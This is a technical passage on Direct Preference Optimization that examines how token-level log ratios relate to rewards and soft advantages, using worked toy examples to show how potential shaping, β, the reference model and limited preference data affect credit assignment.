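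The probabilities alone don't determine the Q-values. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) writes a token's Q-value as the soft value of the prefix plus β times the logarithm of the token's probability, and the soft value can't be recovered from the probabilities. In our example, column (i) corresponds to logits of 0.41 for G and −0.69 for E after A. Column (ii) corresponds to 1.10 and 0, which are the same logits with 0.69 added to each. Both pairs give G a probability of 0.75 and therefore the same log ratio.

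Adding a constant $c$ to all the logits at a prefix raises the implied reward of every possible next token by $c$ and lowers the implied reward of the token that led to the prefix by $c$. This is potential shaping, and Rafailov and colleagues remark that the potential represents this free parameter in practice.

The constant matters for methods that calculate a reward directly from the logits. *LC-ERD* (2026) observes that ordinary language modelling and inferring rewards from demonstrations are optimization problems with the same solutions. It concludes that a language model's logits are soft Q-values and computes a token reward from them. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier reward of this kind, the "endogenous reward". But the standard loss for next-token prediction depends on the logits only through the probabilities,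 so the conclusion in *LC-ERD* holds only up to a constant at each prefix, and two models that behave identically can assign different endogenous rewards to the same token.

*ShiQ* (2025) starts instead with a token reward that the developer supplies. The Bellman equation then uniquely determines the Q-values, including their constants. A method that has only the probabilities can't find the constants this way, and the DPO log ratio doesn't need them because they have already dropped out.

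### Why the running sum is an average of final scores

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, looked at the log ratios from the other direction. Instead of asking which reward a model was trained on, they started from the model's own log ratios and asked what the sum of the first few represents. Write $q_t$ for the sum of the log ratios of the first $t$ tokens, and $\lambda_\theta(y)$ for the log ratio of a complete response, as before. Their Proposition 3.1 states that

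$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_{t+1})}\Big[e^{\lambda_\theta(y)/\beta}\Big]$$

The running sum is thus an exponential average of the totals that the response could still reach if the reference model wrote the rest.

They prove it by induction, starting from the last token, but we can also do it in one step. The exponential of $\lambda_\theta(y)/\beta$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the complete response. That ratio is the product of two others, one for the part already written and one for the continuation $z$. The part already written is the same for every continuation, so its ratio comes out of the average and leaves

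$$\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s_{t+1})\, \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid s_{t+1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s_{t+1})} = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid s_{t+1}) = 1$$

The average therefore equals the ratio for the part already written, and β times its logarithm is $q_t$.

Yuan and colleagues use this to build a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. Such models are usually trained on labels for every step, but they train theirs only on whether the final answer is right, and take each step's reward to be the change in $q$. They call these rewards free because a model trained on whole responses already provides them.

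The proof uses only the fact that probabilities add up to one, so the proposition holds for any two language models with the same vocabulary. For example, if one model was trained on cookery books and the other on court judgments, the running sum of their log ratios is still an exact exponential average of their total log ratios, even though no preferences are involved. The proposition also holds before the first step of DPO training, when the two models are identical and every log ratio is zero. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) discusses a related identity for whole responses, and notes that each setting of the model's parameters has its own implicit reward and that the identity does not imply that training has maximized any particular verifier's reward.

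Proposition 3.1 would be evidence of correct credit only if the model's totals matched the labellers' for the continuations that the average covers. Zhao and colleagues, who weight tokens by the size of their log ratios, tracked those sizes through a training run. The top fifth of tokens at earlier checkpoints had only limited overlap with the top fifth at the end. The proposition held exactly at every checkpoint, so it cannot show which checkpoint had identified the important tokens.

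Yuan and colleagues trained their reward models on 33,000 mathematics instructions with eight solutions each. They then had three language models write up to 64 solutions to each test problem, scored each solution by its lowest step reward and kept the highest-scoring one. The model trained with the DPO loss selected a correct solution 50.4% of the time on average, against 47.8% for their version of Math-Shepherd, which estimates step labels by sampling many completions from each step. However, scoring solutions by the probabilities of an ordinary chat model, with none of this training and no reference model, reached 45.8%.

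They also removed the reference model from both training and scoring, and the average accuracy was still about 50%. Removing it is equivalent to using a uniform reference model, apart from a constant per token that cancels only between steps with the same number of tokens. Two quite different sets of step scores were therefore about equally good for picking solutions, which suggests that success at this task is weak evidence that either set describes individual steps accurately.

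In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the step scores more directly, on a benchmark for locating errors in mathematical solutions. With a small base language model, log ratios from DPO training reached an F1 score of 27.8 out of 100. When they instead trained the running sum at every prefix to predict whether the solution would succeed, the score rose to 39.1. They attribute the weakness of the earlier methods to training that constrains only the total. If the totals were correct for every response in the tree, normalization would leave only one possible set of log ratios. Real training data cover very few of those responses, which creates a separate estimation problem.

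### The effect of β

Proposition 3.2 of Yuan and colleagues shows that the soft prefix value lies between the average total reward over the reference model's continuations and the highest total reward among them. The value approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks towards zero.

These limits apply if the total rewards stay the same and someone trains a new model for each β. For two existing models, changing β in the formula multiplies every log ratio, the average and the maximum by the same factor, so the value keeps the same relative position between the average and the maximum. Multiplying the rewards and β by the same factor does not change the optimal model either, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* points out. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the labellers' choice frequencies fix the size of the reward gaps, so a developer who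 changes only β changes how credit is divided.

The next table shows the log ratios in the four-response example for different values of β. The total rewards are unchanged and the reference model is uniform.

| Token | Token before it | β near 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| B | none | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| G | A or B | 0 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
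| E | A or B | −1.10 | −1.03 | −0.69 | −0.55 |

With β near zero, the log ratio measures how much a token lowers the highest total reward the response can still achieve. No token can raise this maximum, so no log ratio is positive, and every token of the best response gets zero. With a very large β, the log ratio measures how much a token changes the average total reward if the reference model finishes the response. Good tokens then get credit for improving on what the reference model would normally have written.

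The original DPO paper used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, and Yuan and colleagues used 0.05. In our small tree, 0.1 is already close to the lower limit. In a real tree, it also matters that the reference model may be very unlikely to generate the best continuation. If a continuation has reference probability $p$, the soft prefix value is at least the continuation's total reward minus $\beta \log(1/p)$. For a one-in-a-million continuation, the deduction is about 1.4 when β = 0.1 and about 13.8 when β = 1. A small β therefore gives a prefix credit for excellent endings that the reference model would almost never generate.

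Yuan and colleagues see an advantage in a value between the two limits, the average and the maximum. In their view, the average underestimates a step when the model completing it is too weak to solve the problem, and the maximum overestimates a step when one completion succeeds by luck. An intermediate value might reduce both errors, but it could still be far from the right value, and the proposition doesn't indicate which β to choose.

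### The effect of the reference model

The reference model affects the log ratio both as its denominator and through the soft prefix value, which averages over possible continuations drawn from that model. Changing the reference model can therefore move credit between tokens even when labellers' preferences between responses stay the same.

Suppose the reference model writes E after A with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, and is otherwise uniform. The average after A falls from 4 to 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4, so the log ratio of E after A rises from −0.69 to ln(2/2.4) = −0.18. It is closer to zero because E now has most of the weight in the average it is compared with. The credit for A falls because A is now usually followed by E. In the last column of the table, the reference model also writes G after B with probability 0.9. Every column uses β = 1 and the original total rewards.

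| Token | Token before it | Uniform reference | E after A: 0.9 | E after A: 0.9, G after B: 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0.29 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| B | none | −0.41 | −0.10 | 0.07 |
| G | A | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| E | A | −0.69 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| G | B | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| E | B | −0.69 | −0.69 | −1.03 |

In the last column, A has a negative log ratio and B has a positive one, even though labellers prefer A to B whichever token follows and AG is the best response in the tree. A has the lower log ratio only because the reference model usually follows it with the worse second token. The difference between G and E after A is 1.10 in all three columns because these tokens end the response.

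The same effect can give a good token a low reward. Yuan and colleagues suggest that both models may give a good step a high probability, which lowers its reward, and may give a bad step a low probability, which raises its reward. They offer this as a reason why a strong reference model helps little in selecting the best solution.

The choice of reference model also affects whether the log ratios are positive or negative on average. Rafailov and colleagues show that the mean log ratio over the reference model's own next tokens is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is negative whenever the two models differ. Over the trained model's own next tokens, the mean is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is positive whenever they differ. At the prompt in our uniform example, the two means are −0.06 and 0.06. Log ratios therefore tend to be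 negative on text generated by the reference model and positive on text generated by the trained model, regardless of the text's quality.

Rafailov and colleagues used this to explain why the log ratios of preferred and rejected summaries both declined during their summarization run, even though the gap between them grew. Developers often prepare the reference model by training it on the preferred responses alone. If the reference model matches the distribution of those responses well, their mean log ratio has to fall below zero as DPO moves the trained model away from the reference. In that case, a negative total for a preferred response is an expected result of the setup.

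Replacing the reference model after training has a different effect from training with another reference. In the table, the total rewards stayed fixed and DPO produced a new model for each reference. If someone instead keeps the trained model and puts another model in the denominator, the total rewards of whole responses change too, and the log ratios become soft advantages for the new totals. Gao and colleagues deliberately replace the reference during reinforcement learning with the model that generated the current batch of text, so that the scores measure improvement over that model. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), which studies token rewards in models trained on demonstrations, recommends an earlier checkpoint of the same model as the baseline. The soft values of the checkpoint and the trained model stay close, which narrows the range of the rewards and steadies later training.

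### Token reward or soft advantage

Researchers describe the log ratio as either a reward or an advantage. Zhao and colleagues treat it as the token's reward. Gao and colleagues cite several papers that turn the log ratio of a whole response into token rewards in this way and use them for reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues instead define the reward of a step as an advantage, the difference between two successive values. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) also identify the log ratio with the optimal advantage, then multiply it by scores GPT-4 gave each sentence for qualities such as correctness and clarity.

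Some papers describe the log ratio as both a reward and an advantage. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) explains that DPO expresses the optimal advantage as an implicit immediate reward. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) call the quantity in their coloured summaries the DPO reward and, equivalently, the advantage.

The two descriptions agree only when the log ratios themselves are the token rewards. The normalization condition then makes the soft value zero at every prefix, so there is no change in future value to add, and a token's reward equals its soft advantage. For every other token reward in the class, the log ratio is still the soft advantage but differs from the reward for at least some tokens. We can therefore read the log ratio as a token's reward only if the true reward is normalized for this β and this reference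 model.

The museum example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose labellers care only about the hour. An answer with the correct "five" has a total reward of 1, an answer with "six" has 0, and "At" and "Around" make no difference to anyone. The reference model starts with either word half the time. It gets the hour right 90% of the time after "At" but only 50% of the time after "Around". With β = 1, the log ratios of the two correct answers are:

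| Answer | First word | "five" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At five | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Around five | −0.17 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The totals are equal, as they should be. The −0.17 for "Around" is correct as a soft advantage, because the reference model is more likely to name the wrong hour after that word. "Five" then gets 0.38 for avoiding an error that was quite likely at that point. Reading −0.17 as a token reward would wrongly suggest that labellers dislike the word "Around".

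Some training methods must account for this difference. In *SPPD*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) compare pairs of possible next steps in a mathematical solution. They model the preference between two steps as depending on each step's immediate reward, so they need to remove the change in future value from the log ratio. They estimate that change with a separate model that scores partial solutions, and subtract it in the loss. (The sign of this term is reversed in the lemma they start from but correct in the loss.) They point out that ordinary step-level DPO sets these future values to zero, which treats a step's log ratio as its reward.

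## Why limited data leave the log ratios open as well

Exact preferences between all responses, as in the four-response example, determine the log ratios for a given β and reference model. A real dataset has one or a few pairs for each prompt, so nearly all of the tree has no label, and many sets of log ratios fit the data equally well.

Limited data add to the uncertainty from potential shaping, but more comparisons can reduce this added uncertainty. Two DPO models that fit the same few pairs usually disagree about other pairs, and labels for those pairs would show which model is closer to the truth. No further comparison can distinguish between token rewards that are equivalent under potential shaping.

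A model of the four-response tree has three free probabilities, for A at the start, G after A and G after B. Each pair with a known choice frequency gives one equation, so three pairs are enough if together they link all four responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO loss has exactly one optimum if every response has a positive probability of entering a comparison. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that without this coverage, a model can be optimal if it agrees with the ideal model on just the responses in the data, and the loss is flat elsewhere. A real tree has far more free probabilities, so it needs far more pairs.

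### Tokens before the first difference

Suppose the data for a prompt consist of one pair, and labellers choose AG over AE 75% of the time. With β = 1 and a uniform reference model, the difference between the two responses' log ratios is

$$\log \frac{P(A)\,P(G \mid A)}{P(A)\,P(E \mid A)} = \log \frac{P(G \mid A)}{P(E \mid A)}$$

The probability of A cancels out. Any model that writes G three times as often as E after A fits this pair perfectly. If the model writes A with probability 2/3, as it would with complete data, A has a log ratio of 0.29. If it writes A with probability 0.1, the log ratio is −1.61. The loss is the same, but a heatmap would show A as mildly good in the first case and very bad in the second.

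The cancellation also holds at every step of training. *TAB-PO* (2026), which presents a method for training models to write structured records, points out that the gradient terms of the two responses cancel exactly up to the first token where they differ. After that, even identical brackets and field names follow different prefixes, so their terms need not cancel. If the model gives a correct opening token too little probability, a pair whose responses share that opening does not directly correct it.

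Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, found that more than 90% of the entries in a typical pair's DPO gradient were close to zero, compared with 4–20% for ordinary training on the preferred response alone. They tested five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They attribute the difference to tokens that the two responses share, particularly near the beginning, and expect it to shrink or vanish when the responses have nothing in common.

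The log ratio of A can move away from zero even when the gradient for A is zero. In a neural network, the update that favours G over E changes parameters that also help to compute the probability of A, so this log ratio moves even though no label for this prompt gives information about A. If the model instead stored separate logits for every prefix, the probability of A would stay at 0.5.

### Equal derivatives and unequal log ratios

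Wang and colleagues showed that every token of the preferred response has the same weight in the DPO gradient. The derivative of the loss with respect to each of these tokens' log probabilities is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin, the difference between the log ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. The loss therefore falls at the same rate whether the log probability rises for the word that persuaded the labeller or for the comma after it. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, stress that equal coefficients do not mean equal gradients, because each token's contribution also depends on its prefix and on the parameters that tokens share.

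Part of the difference comes from the softmax. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the gradient for the logit of each candidate token $v$ in the preferred response:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{t,v}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v = y_t] - \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[v = y_t]$ is 1 for the token that the response contains and 0 for the others. Suppose each prefix has only two candidate tokens and its own logits. A small gradient step then raises the log probability of the preferred response's token by an amount proportional to $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. The increase is 2,500 times as large for a token with probability 0.5 as for one with probability 0.99.

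After that first step, a heatmap of the preferred response mostly shows where the reference model was unsure. These places may match what the labellers cared about, since a model is often unsure of facts. But the model may equally well be unsure about word choices that didn't matter to them, such as "big" or "large".

Saini and colleagues tried to separate informative tokens from uninformative ones by counting words. In a standard set of human preferences, 69 token types, mostly function words and punctuation, make up 55.1% of all response tokens. They gave a separate reward model only the frequent tokens of each response, and its rankings agreed with the human labels 51.7% of the time, barely above chance. With the frequent tokens removed instead, agreement was 61.4%, against 67.8% for complete responses. (Deleting words also damages length and coherence. Deleting as many tokens at random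 gave 56.7%.)

Dropping frequent tokens from the DPO score raised one model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 49.7% to 52.8%. But the method used word counts to treat "the" differently from a false figure. The standard DPO loss has the same derivative with respect to each token's log ratio.

### Where the remaining probability goes

A preference pair constrains the ratio between the probabilities of two responses, but not their total. Suppose a third token, H, can also follow A, and the reference model gives G, E and H a probability of one third each. The preference for G over E requires G to be three times as probable as E. Probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0 for G, E and H satisfy this, and so do 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. In the second case, the preferred token G has a log ratio of −0.11, while H, which no labeller has seen, has a log ratio of 0.59.

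The same freedom can move credit between positions. If the only data for the original tree are comparisons of AG with BE, and labellers choose AG six times out of seven, the target margin is ln 6, or 1.79. One way to fit it is to raise the probability of A to 6/7 and leave the second tokens at one half. Another is to leave A at one half, raise G after A to 0.6 and lower E after B to 0.1. In both cases AG is six times as probable as BE. The last column shows the log ratios that exact preferences between all four responses would give.

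| Token | Token before it | A raised to 6/7 | A left at 1/2 | All preferences known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0.54 | 0 | 0.29 |
| B | none | −1.25 | 0 | −0.41 |
| G | A | 0 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| E | B | 0 | −1.61 | −0.69 |

The margin is 1.79 in every column, so all three models have the same loss on this pair. The first heatmap attributes the whole preference to the opening tokens. In the second, the opening tokens are blank and E gets nearly all the blame.

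The fits differ in the probabilities they give the two responses outside the pair. The first model raises AE from 0.25 to 0.43. The second raises BG to 0.45, which makes it more probable than AG, the response that labellers preferred. The first model predicts that labellers would choose BG over AE 14% of the time, and the second predicts 69%. The true figure in the example is 60%, so a batch of labels for that pair would be strong evidence against the first model.

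### Minimizers of the DPO loss

*C2-DPO* (2025) describes one pair as two unknown probabilities with one constraint, which leaves a line of solutions, and at one end both probabilities are zero. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this lack of a unique solution "likelihood underdetermination", because adding the same constant to both log probabilities leaves the loss unchanged.

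*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) proves that, under two conditions, infinitely many minimizers put probability on responses that nobody compared. It must be possible to change the log probabilities of the responses in the data without changing any of the compared differences, and each prompt must have at least one response outside the data. The proof lowers the probability of some compared responses and moves that probability to unseen ones, so the total remains one.

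The paper's first condition always holds when both responses in each pair answer the same prompt, since we can lower the log probabilities of all compared responses equally. The paper calls this condition the harder one to satisfy and gives conflicting labels as an example, but their effect is to give the loss a minimum at a finite margin. In the paper's example, a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two labels, one favoring the first response over the second and one favoring the second over the first. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 minimize the loss. So do 0, 0 and 1 (as a limit), which put all the probability on the response that appears in neither label.

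If each pair has only one label, the best-fitting margin is infinite. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the case where no response occurs in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response. A model is then a global minimizer exactly when every rejected response has zero probability and every preferred response has nonzero probability. Such a model can put nearly all its probability on text that never appeared in training. The value of β affects how fast training approaches such a solution, but not which solutions are optimal.

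The effect doesn't depend on having a separate parameter for each response, which real networks don't have. The *Scaling Laws* paper also trained a small recurrent network on a tree with three choices at each step. The data consisted of one preference between two paths, and training began, as usual, with imitation of the preferred path. Under DPO and two related methods, both paths in the pair lost probability and some unseen paths gained a substantial share.

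### What training selects

A training run ends with one model, so something other than the labels must determine which minimizer it reaches. In linear regression with many exact solutions, gradient descent reaches the one closest to its starting point, because every step stays within the span of the data. *Direction Matters* (2020) reviews this result. DPO normally starts from the reference model, so we might expect training to find a solution near it, though only in the sense of distance between parameters.

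The pair AG over BE shows how much this matters. The first column below gives the result of starting from the uniform reference model, with a separate logit for each token at each prefix, and following the DPO gradient in tiny steps until the margin reaches ln 6. The second column shows a different way of staying close to the reference, which is to choose the model with the smallest forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, among all models with that margin. This model leaves AE and BG with a probability of exactly 0.25 each.

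| Token | Token before it | Gradient descent on separate logits | Smallest forward KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| B | none | −0.75 | −0.44 |
| G | A | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| E | B | −0.40 | −0.81 |

Given the same labels, gradient descent makes B the worst token in the pair, while the divergence rule makes E the worst.

Gradient descent favours the opening tokens here because both responses update the logits at the first position, while only one updates the logits after A and only the other updates those after B. This may bear on a finding in *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) that DPO models differed from their reference model mostly in the first tokens of a response. *Shallow Preference Signals* presents this finding as support for its hypothesis that the preference signal in such datasets is concentrated near the start of a response. In the small tree, a similar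 pattern appears at the first position even though the data contain no information about where the preference lies.

The log ratios also depend on when training stops, because with a single label the margin keeps growing. In the same calculation, B has nearly twice the negative log ratio of E when the margin is 1.79, but only about 1.1 times as much when it is 19. Stopping early therefore changes how the blame is divided between B and E, and also leaves the log ratios smaller in magnitude.

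*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves a result about very long training with logistic loss. If a linear model can classify every training example correctly, its parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to the one that maximizes the smallest margin for parameters of a given length. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) notes that such a model can classify every example correctly whenever the examples are linearly independent. Linear independence is plausible with billions of parameters. Sasaki and Sato extend the result to DPO by treating the network as linear in its parameters near the starting point, but they acknowledge that this approximation may fail during the training of large models.

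Even where the approximation holds, ordinary DPO runs probably stop far short of the limit. Near the limit, a small set of difficult pairs would account for nearly all of the accumulated gradient weight. Sasaki and Sato found that the top tenth of pairs accounted for only 11–12% of that weight after one epoch. For two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the share rose to 44% and 52% after three epochs.

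Developers can choose a rule themselves by adding a regularizer. Fisch and colleagues add the forward KL divergence to the DPO loss, which favours models close to the reference among those that fit the pairs almost equally well. Guo and colleagues show that DPO's loss contains a regularizer that the usual implementation evaluates only on labelled responses. If a developer evaluates it on all responses and an optimum exists, every unlabelled response has the same ratio of trained to reference probability at that optimum. These rules prevent the collapse onto unseen text, but they depend on assumptions about responses that nobody judged.

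Changing β changes the heatmap but doesn't remove the ambiguity. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with values of β from 0.1 down to 0.005. At every value, the log ratios of whole responses ranked 72–77% of held-out pairs correctly. A small share of tokens had large changes in probability, and that share grew as β fell. Some of this is expected even with complete data, because the soft advantage depends on β. Still, stable accuracy on pairs doesn't indicate that the token values are stable.

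### How token rankings drift during training

The top-ranked tokens changed considerably during the DPO run that Zhao and colleagues tracked. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for one epoch on 2,000 samples with β = 0.1, saved 15 evenly spaced checkpoints and ranked the tokens of 200 diagnostic samples by the size of their log ratios. The rankings gradually came to resemble the final one. The sets of top-ranked tokens from early and late stages overlapped by 56%. Chance alone would give 20% for the top fifth of tokens, which is the share they plot, so the early rankings contain some lasting information. But a heatmap from an early checkpoint would highlight many tokens that a later one would not.

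The log ratios also varied most where the reference model was uncertain, as we would expect from the softmax calculation. The rank correlation between the reference model's entropy at a position and the variance of the log ratio over the later checkpoints was 0.86.

Zhao and colleagues also report an experiment on the token weights learned by their own method, Se-DPO. A small network computes each weight from the size of the log ratio and the reference model's entropy. During training, the correlation with the final weights rose from 0.493 to 1.0, which it must reach because the last checkpoint is compared with itself. The fifth of tokens with the largest weights early in training had a 33.6% overlap with the final top fifth. These figures describe learned weights from a different training run, so they don't measure how much ordinary DPO log ratios drift.

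Zhao and colleagues think the gradual stabilization suggests that noisy token scores are a feature of early training and not a lasting flaw of the log ratio. But their data also fit a run settling into one of many solutions. In their main experiments, the learning rate falls along a cosine curve towards the end. If they used the same schedule here, late checkpoints would resemble the last one whether or not its ranking was right.

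### Whether shared parameters settle the division

A defender of heatmaps could fairly object that the small examples treat every prefix separately, while a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts. If false figures lose comparisons in thousands of differently worded summaries, a single change that makes false figures less probable may fit the data better than thousands of unrelated adjustments. The model would then give sensible totals to responses that no labeller saw, and its log ratios would be close to the true soft advantages. The false salary that Rafailov and colleagues planted in a summary stood out in this way.

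This is a good reply to the problem of limited data, since learning from examples always depends on such generalization. It doesn't help with potential shaping, because a network that generalized perfectly would still yield soft advantages for one β and one reference model. Whether a particular network generalizes well enough is an empirical question, and existing results are mixed.

Fisch and colleagues study an extreme form of parameter sharing, in which a model gives each word the same score wherever it occurs. They train the model with DPO on a preferred and a rejected response of equal length. Probability moves away from the preferred response and towards one that just repeats the word that most distinguishes the two. The effect is strongest when the responses are similar, so stopping training early enough to limit the damage on similar pairs can leave dissimilar pairs poorly fitted.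 No real language model shares parameters this crudely, but larger networks also have shortcuts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that weaker models extrapolate much more from response length than stronger ones do. A network that relies on length to fit preferences could change the log ratios of tokens unrelated to what the labellers disliked.

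Sharing can also make the result depend on which pairs people compared. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses, unlimited labels and a model too restricted to represent the ideal solution. In this example, DPO can move the model in the right direction, the wrong direction or perhaps not at all, depending on how often each pair occurs.

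One could first train several models from the same reference model on the same pairs, changing only the random order of the data. If the models predict held-out choices equally well but assign different credit to individual tokens, the shared parameters have not determined how credit is divided. A second set of runs could keep the same prompts and labellers but change the responses being compared. Agreement across all these runs would be encouraging but not conclusive, because every run could have learned the same shortcut.

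A stronger test needs a task with a known answer. Researchers could score whole responses with a program, generate preferences from those scores and train a model on one pair per prompt. For prompts outside the training data, they could then sample many continuations from the reference model at each prefix, score them and estimate the true soft advantage of every token. Comparing these estimates with the trained model's log ratios would measure the error from limited data. The poor error-finding scores that Gao and colleagues reported for DPO log ratios don't measure this error separately, because even an exact soft advantage need not be lowest at the step where a solution goes wrong.

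## Which calculations depend on the choice of potential

Potential shaping changes the results of only some calculations that use token rewards. One can check a calculation by repeating it with an equivalent token reward. If the result changes for some potential, no number of comparisons between whole responses can determine it. Skalse and colleagues base their catalogue of ambiguities on the same idea, that whether an ambiguity in the reward is a problem depends on what the reward is used to compute.

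For many common quantities, we can tell from the definition of shaping whether they depend on the choice of potential. In the table, x is the prompt, s is an unfinished prefix, s′ is a later prefix of the same response, and T is the number of tokens in the response.

| Quantity | What shaping adds to it |
|---|---|
| Total reward of a response | −Φ(x) |
| Sum of the rewards from s to the end | −Φ(s) |
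| Sum of the rewards from the prompt to s | Φ(s) − Φ(x) |
| Reward of one token or step, from s to s′ | Φ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| Average reward per token | −Φ(x)/T |

We can compare two responses by one of these quantities only if shaping adds the same amount to both.

### Totals, remainders and optimal policies

Total rewards meet this condition for responses to the same prompt, so their differences stay the same. The same is true of the rewards summed from the end of a shared prefix to the end of each response. If two solutions to a mathematical problem share their first three steps and then diverge, shaping changes the sum of the remaining rewards by −Φ(s) in both, where s is the state after the third step. If we compare only the rewards for the two fourth steps, the difference also depends on the potentials after those steps, which can be any numbers.

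The prefix has to be the same too. In column (i) of the four-response example, where the reward is spread over both tokens, G is worth the same after A as after B. In column (ii), where the reward is all on the last token, G is worth 0.69 more after A. The comparisons therefore don't determine whether G is worth more after A than after B.

The best way to choose tokens also stays the same. Ng and colleagues proved that, in environments with a discount factor γ, adding the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states with its qualifications. Apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor and adding a constant, no other change to the reward of each move preserves the optimal policies in every environment, though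 other changes can preserve them in environments with special structure.

For text, the proof takes two sentences. Shaping changes the average total reward that any model earns on a prompt by −Φ(x), and it doesn't affect the KL penalty, which depends only on probabilities. The KL-regularized objective therefore changes by the same amount for every model, so the ranking of models stays the same, even among the limited set that a given network can represent. *Beyond Imitation* proves the regularized result token by token. Shaping lowers the soft value of each prefix by its potential, so $V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s)$, and

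$$r'(s,a) + V'(sa) - V'(s) = r(s,a) + V(sa) - V(s)$$

Together with the reference model and β, the right-hand side determines the optimal next-token probabilities, so these don't change either. But rescaling the rewards can change them once there is a KL penalty, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

A search algorithm has to compare unfinished responses, and the rewards collected so far are not enough for this. After one token, A is 0.69 ahead of B in column (i) and level with it in column (ii). Adding the soft value of the prefix to these rewards fixes this by giving the same scores in both columns. With β = 1 and a uniform reference model, A scores 1.39 and B scores 0.69.

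In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues used a sum of this kind that included the reference model's log probabilities. They showed that it equals β times the log probability of the partial response under the optimal model, plus a constant that depends on the prompt. Searching for high reward is then the same as ordinary beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial responses at each step. Keeping five beams instead of one raised the win rate of DPO summaries by 10–15% on 256 Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell.

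### Temporal-difference errors

Many reinforcement learning methods train a critic, a function $V(s)$ that predicts the reward still to come after a prefix. They then judge each token by its temporal-difference error, which measures how much better things went at that token than the critic had predicted:

$$\delta_t = r(s_t, y_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If we shape the reward and also replace the critic $V$ with $V - \Phi$, the potentials in this formula cancel and the error stays the same. If we shape the reward but keep $V$, the error changes by $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$.

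Suppose the critic predicts the average remaining reward when a model picks every token with probability one half. The critic for column (i) has a value of 0.90 at the prompt and 0.55 after A. The matching critic for column (ii) has a value of 0.90 at the prompt and 1.24 after A. The error of A is about 0.35 in both cases. But if we combine the rewards of column (ii) with the critic for column (i), the error is −0.35, which makes A look like a mistake even though no preference has changed.

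*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward of each action in each state. One learner receives shaping rewards. The other doesn't, but starts with each Q-value raised by the potential of its state. Wiewiora proved that the two make identical updates if they have the same experiences. Their Q-values therefore always differ by the state's potential, which is the same for every action in that state. Any rule that chooses actions using only differences between Q-values, such as softmax, thus gives both learners the same action probabilities.

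Shaping is equivalent to changing the learner's initial values, so two learners that start with the same values can learn quite differently if only one uses shaping. Wiewiora warns that a badly chosen potential can slow learning just as bad initial values can. In tasks where the learner must reach a goal, initial values that are too low can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

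Bahrpeyma cautions against extending this equivalence from tables to neural networks. He cites a 2025 experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential improved deep reinforcement learning, even though in theory the constant makes no difference. For methods that train a policy together with a critic, *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) requires the critic to receive the shaped reward consistently, both in training and in the targets it learns from.

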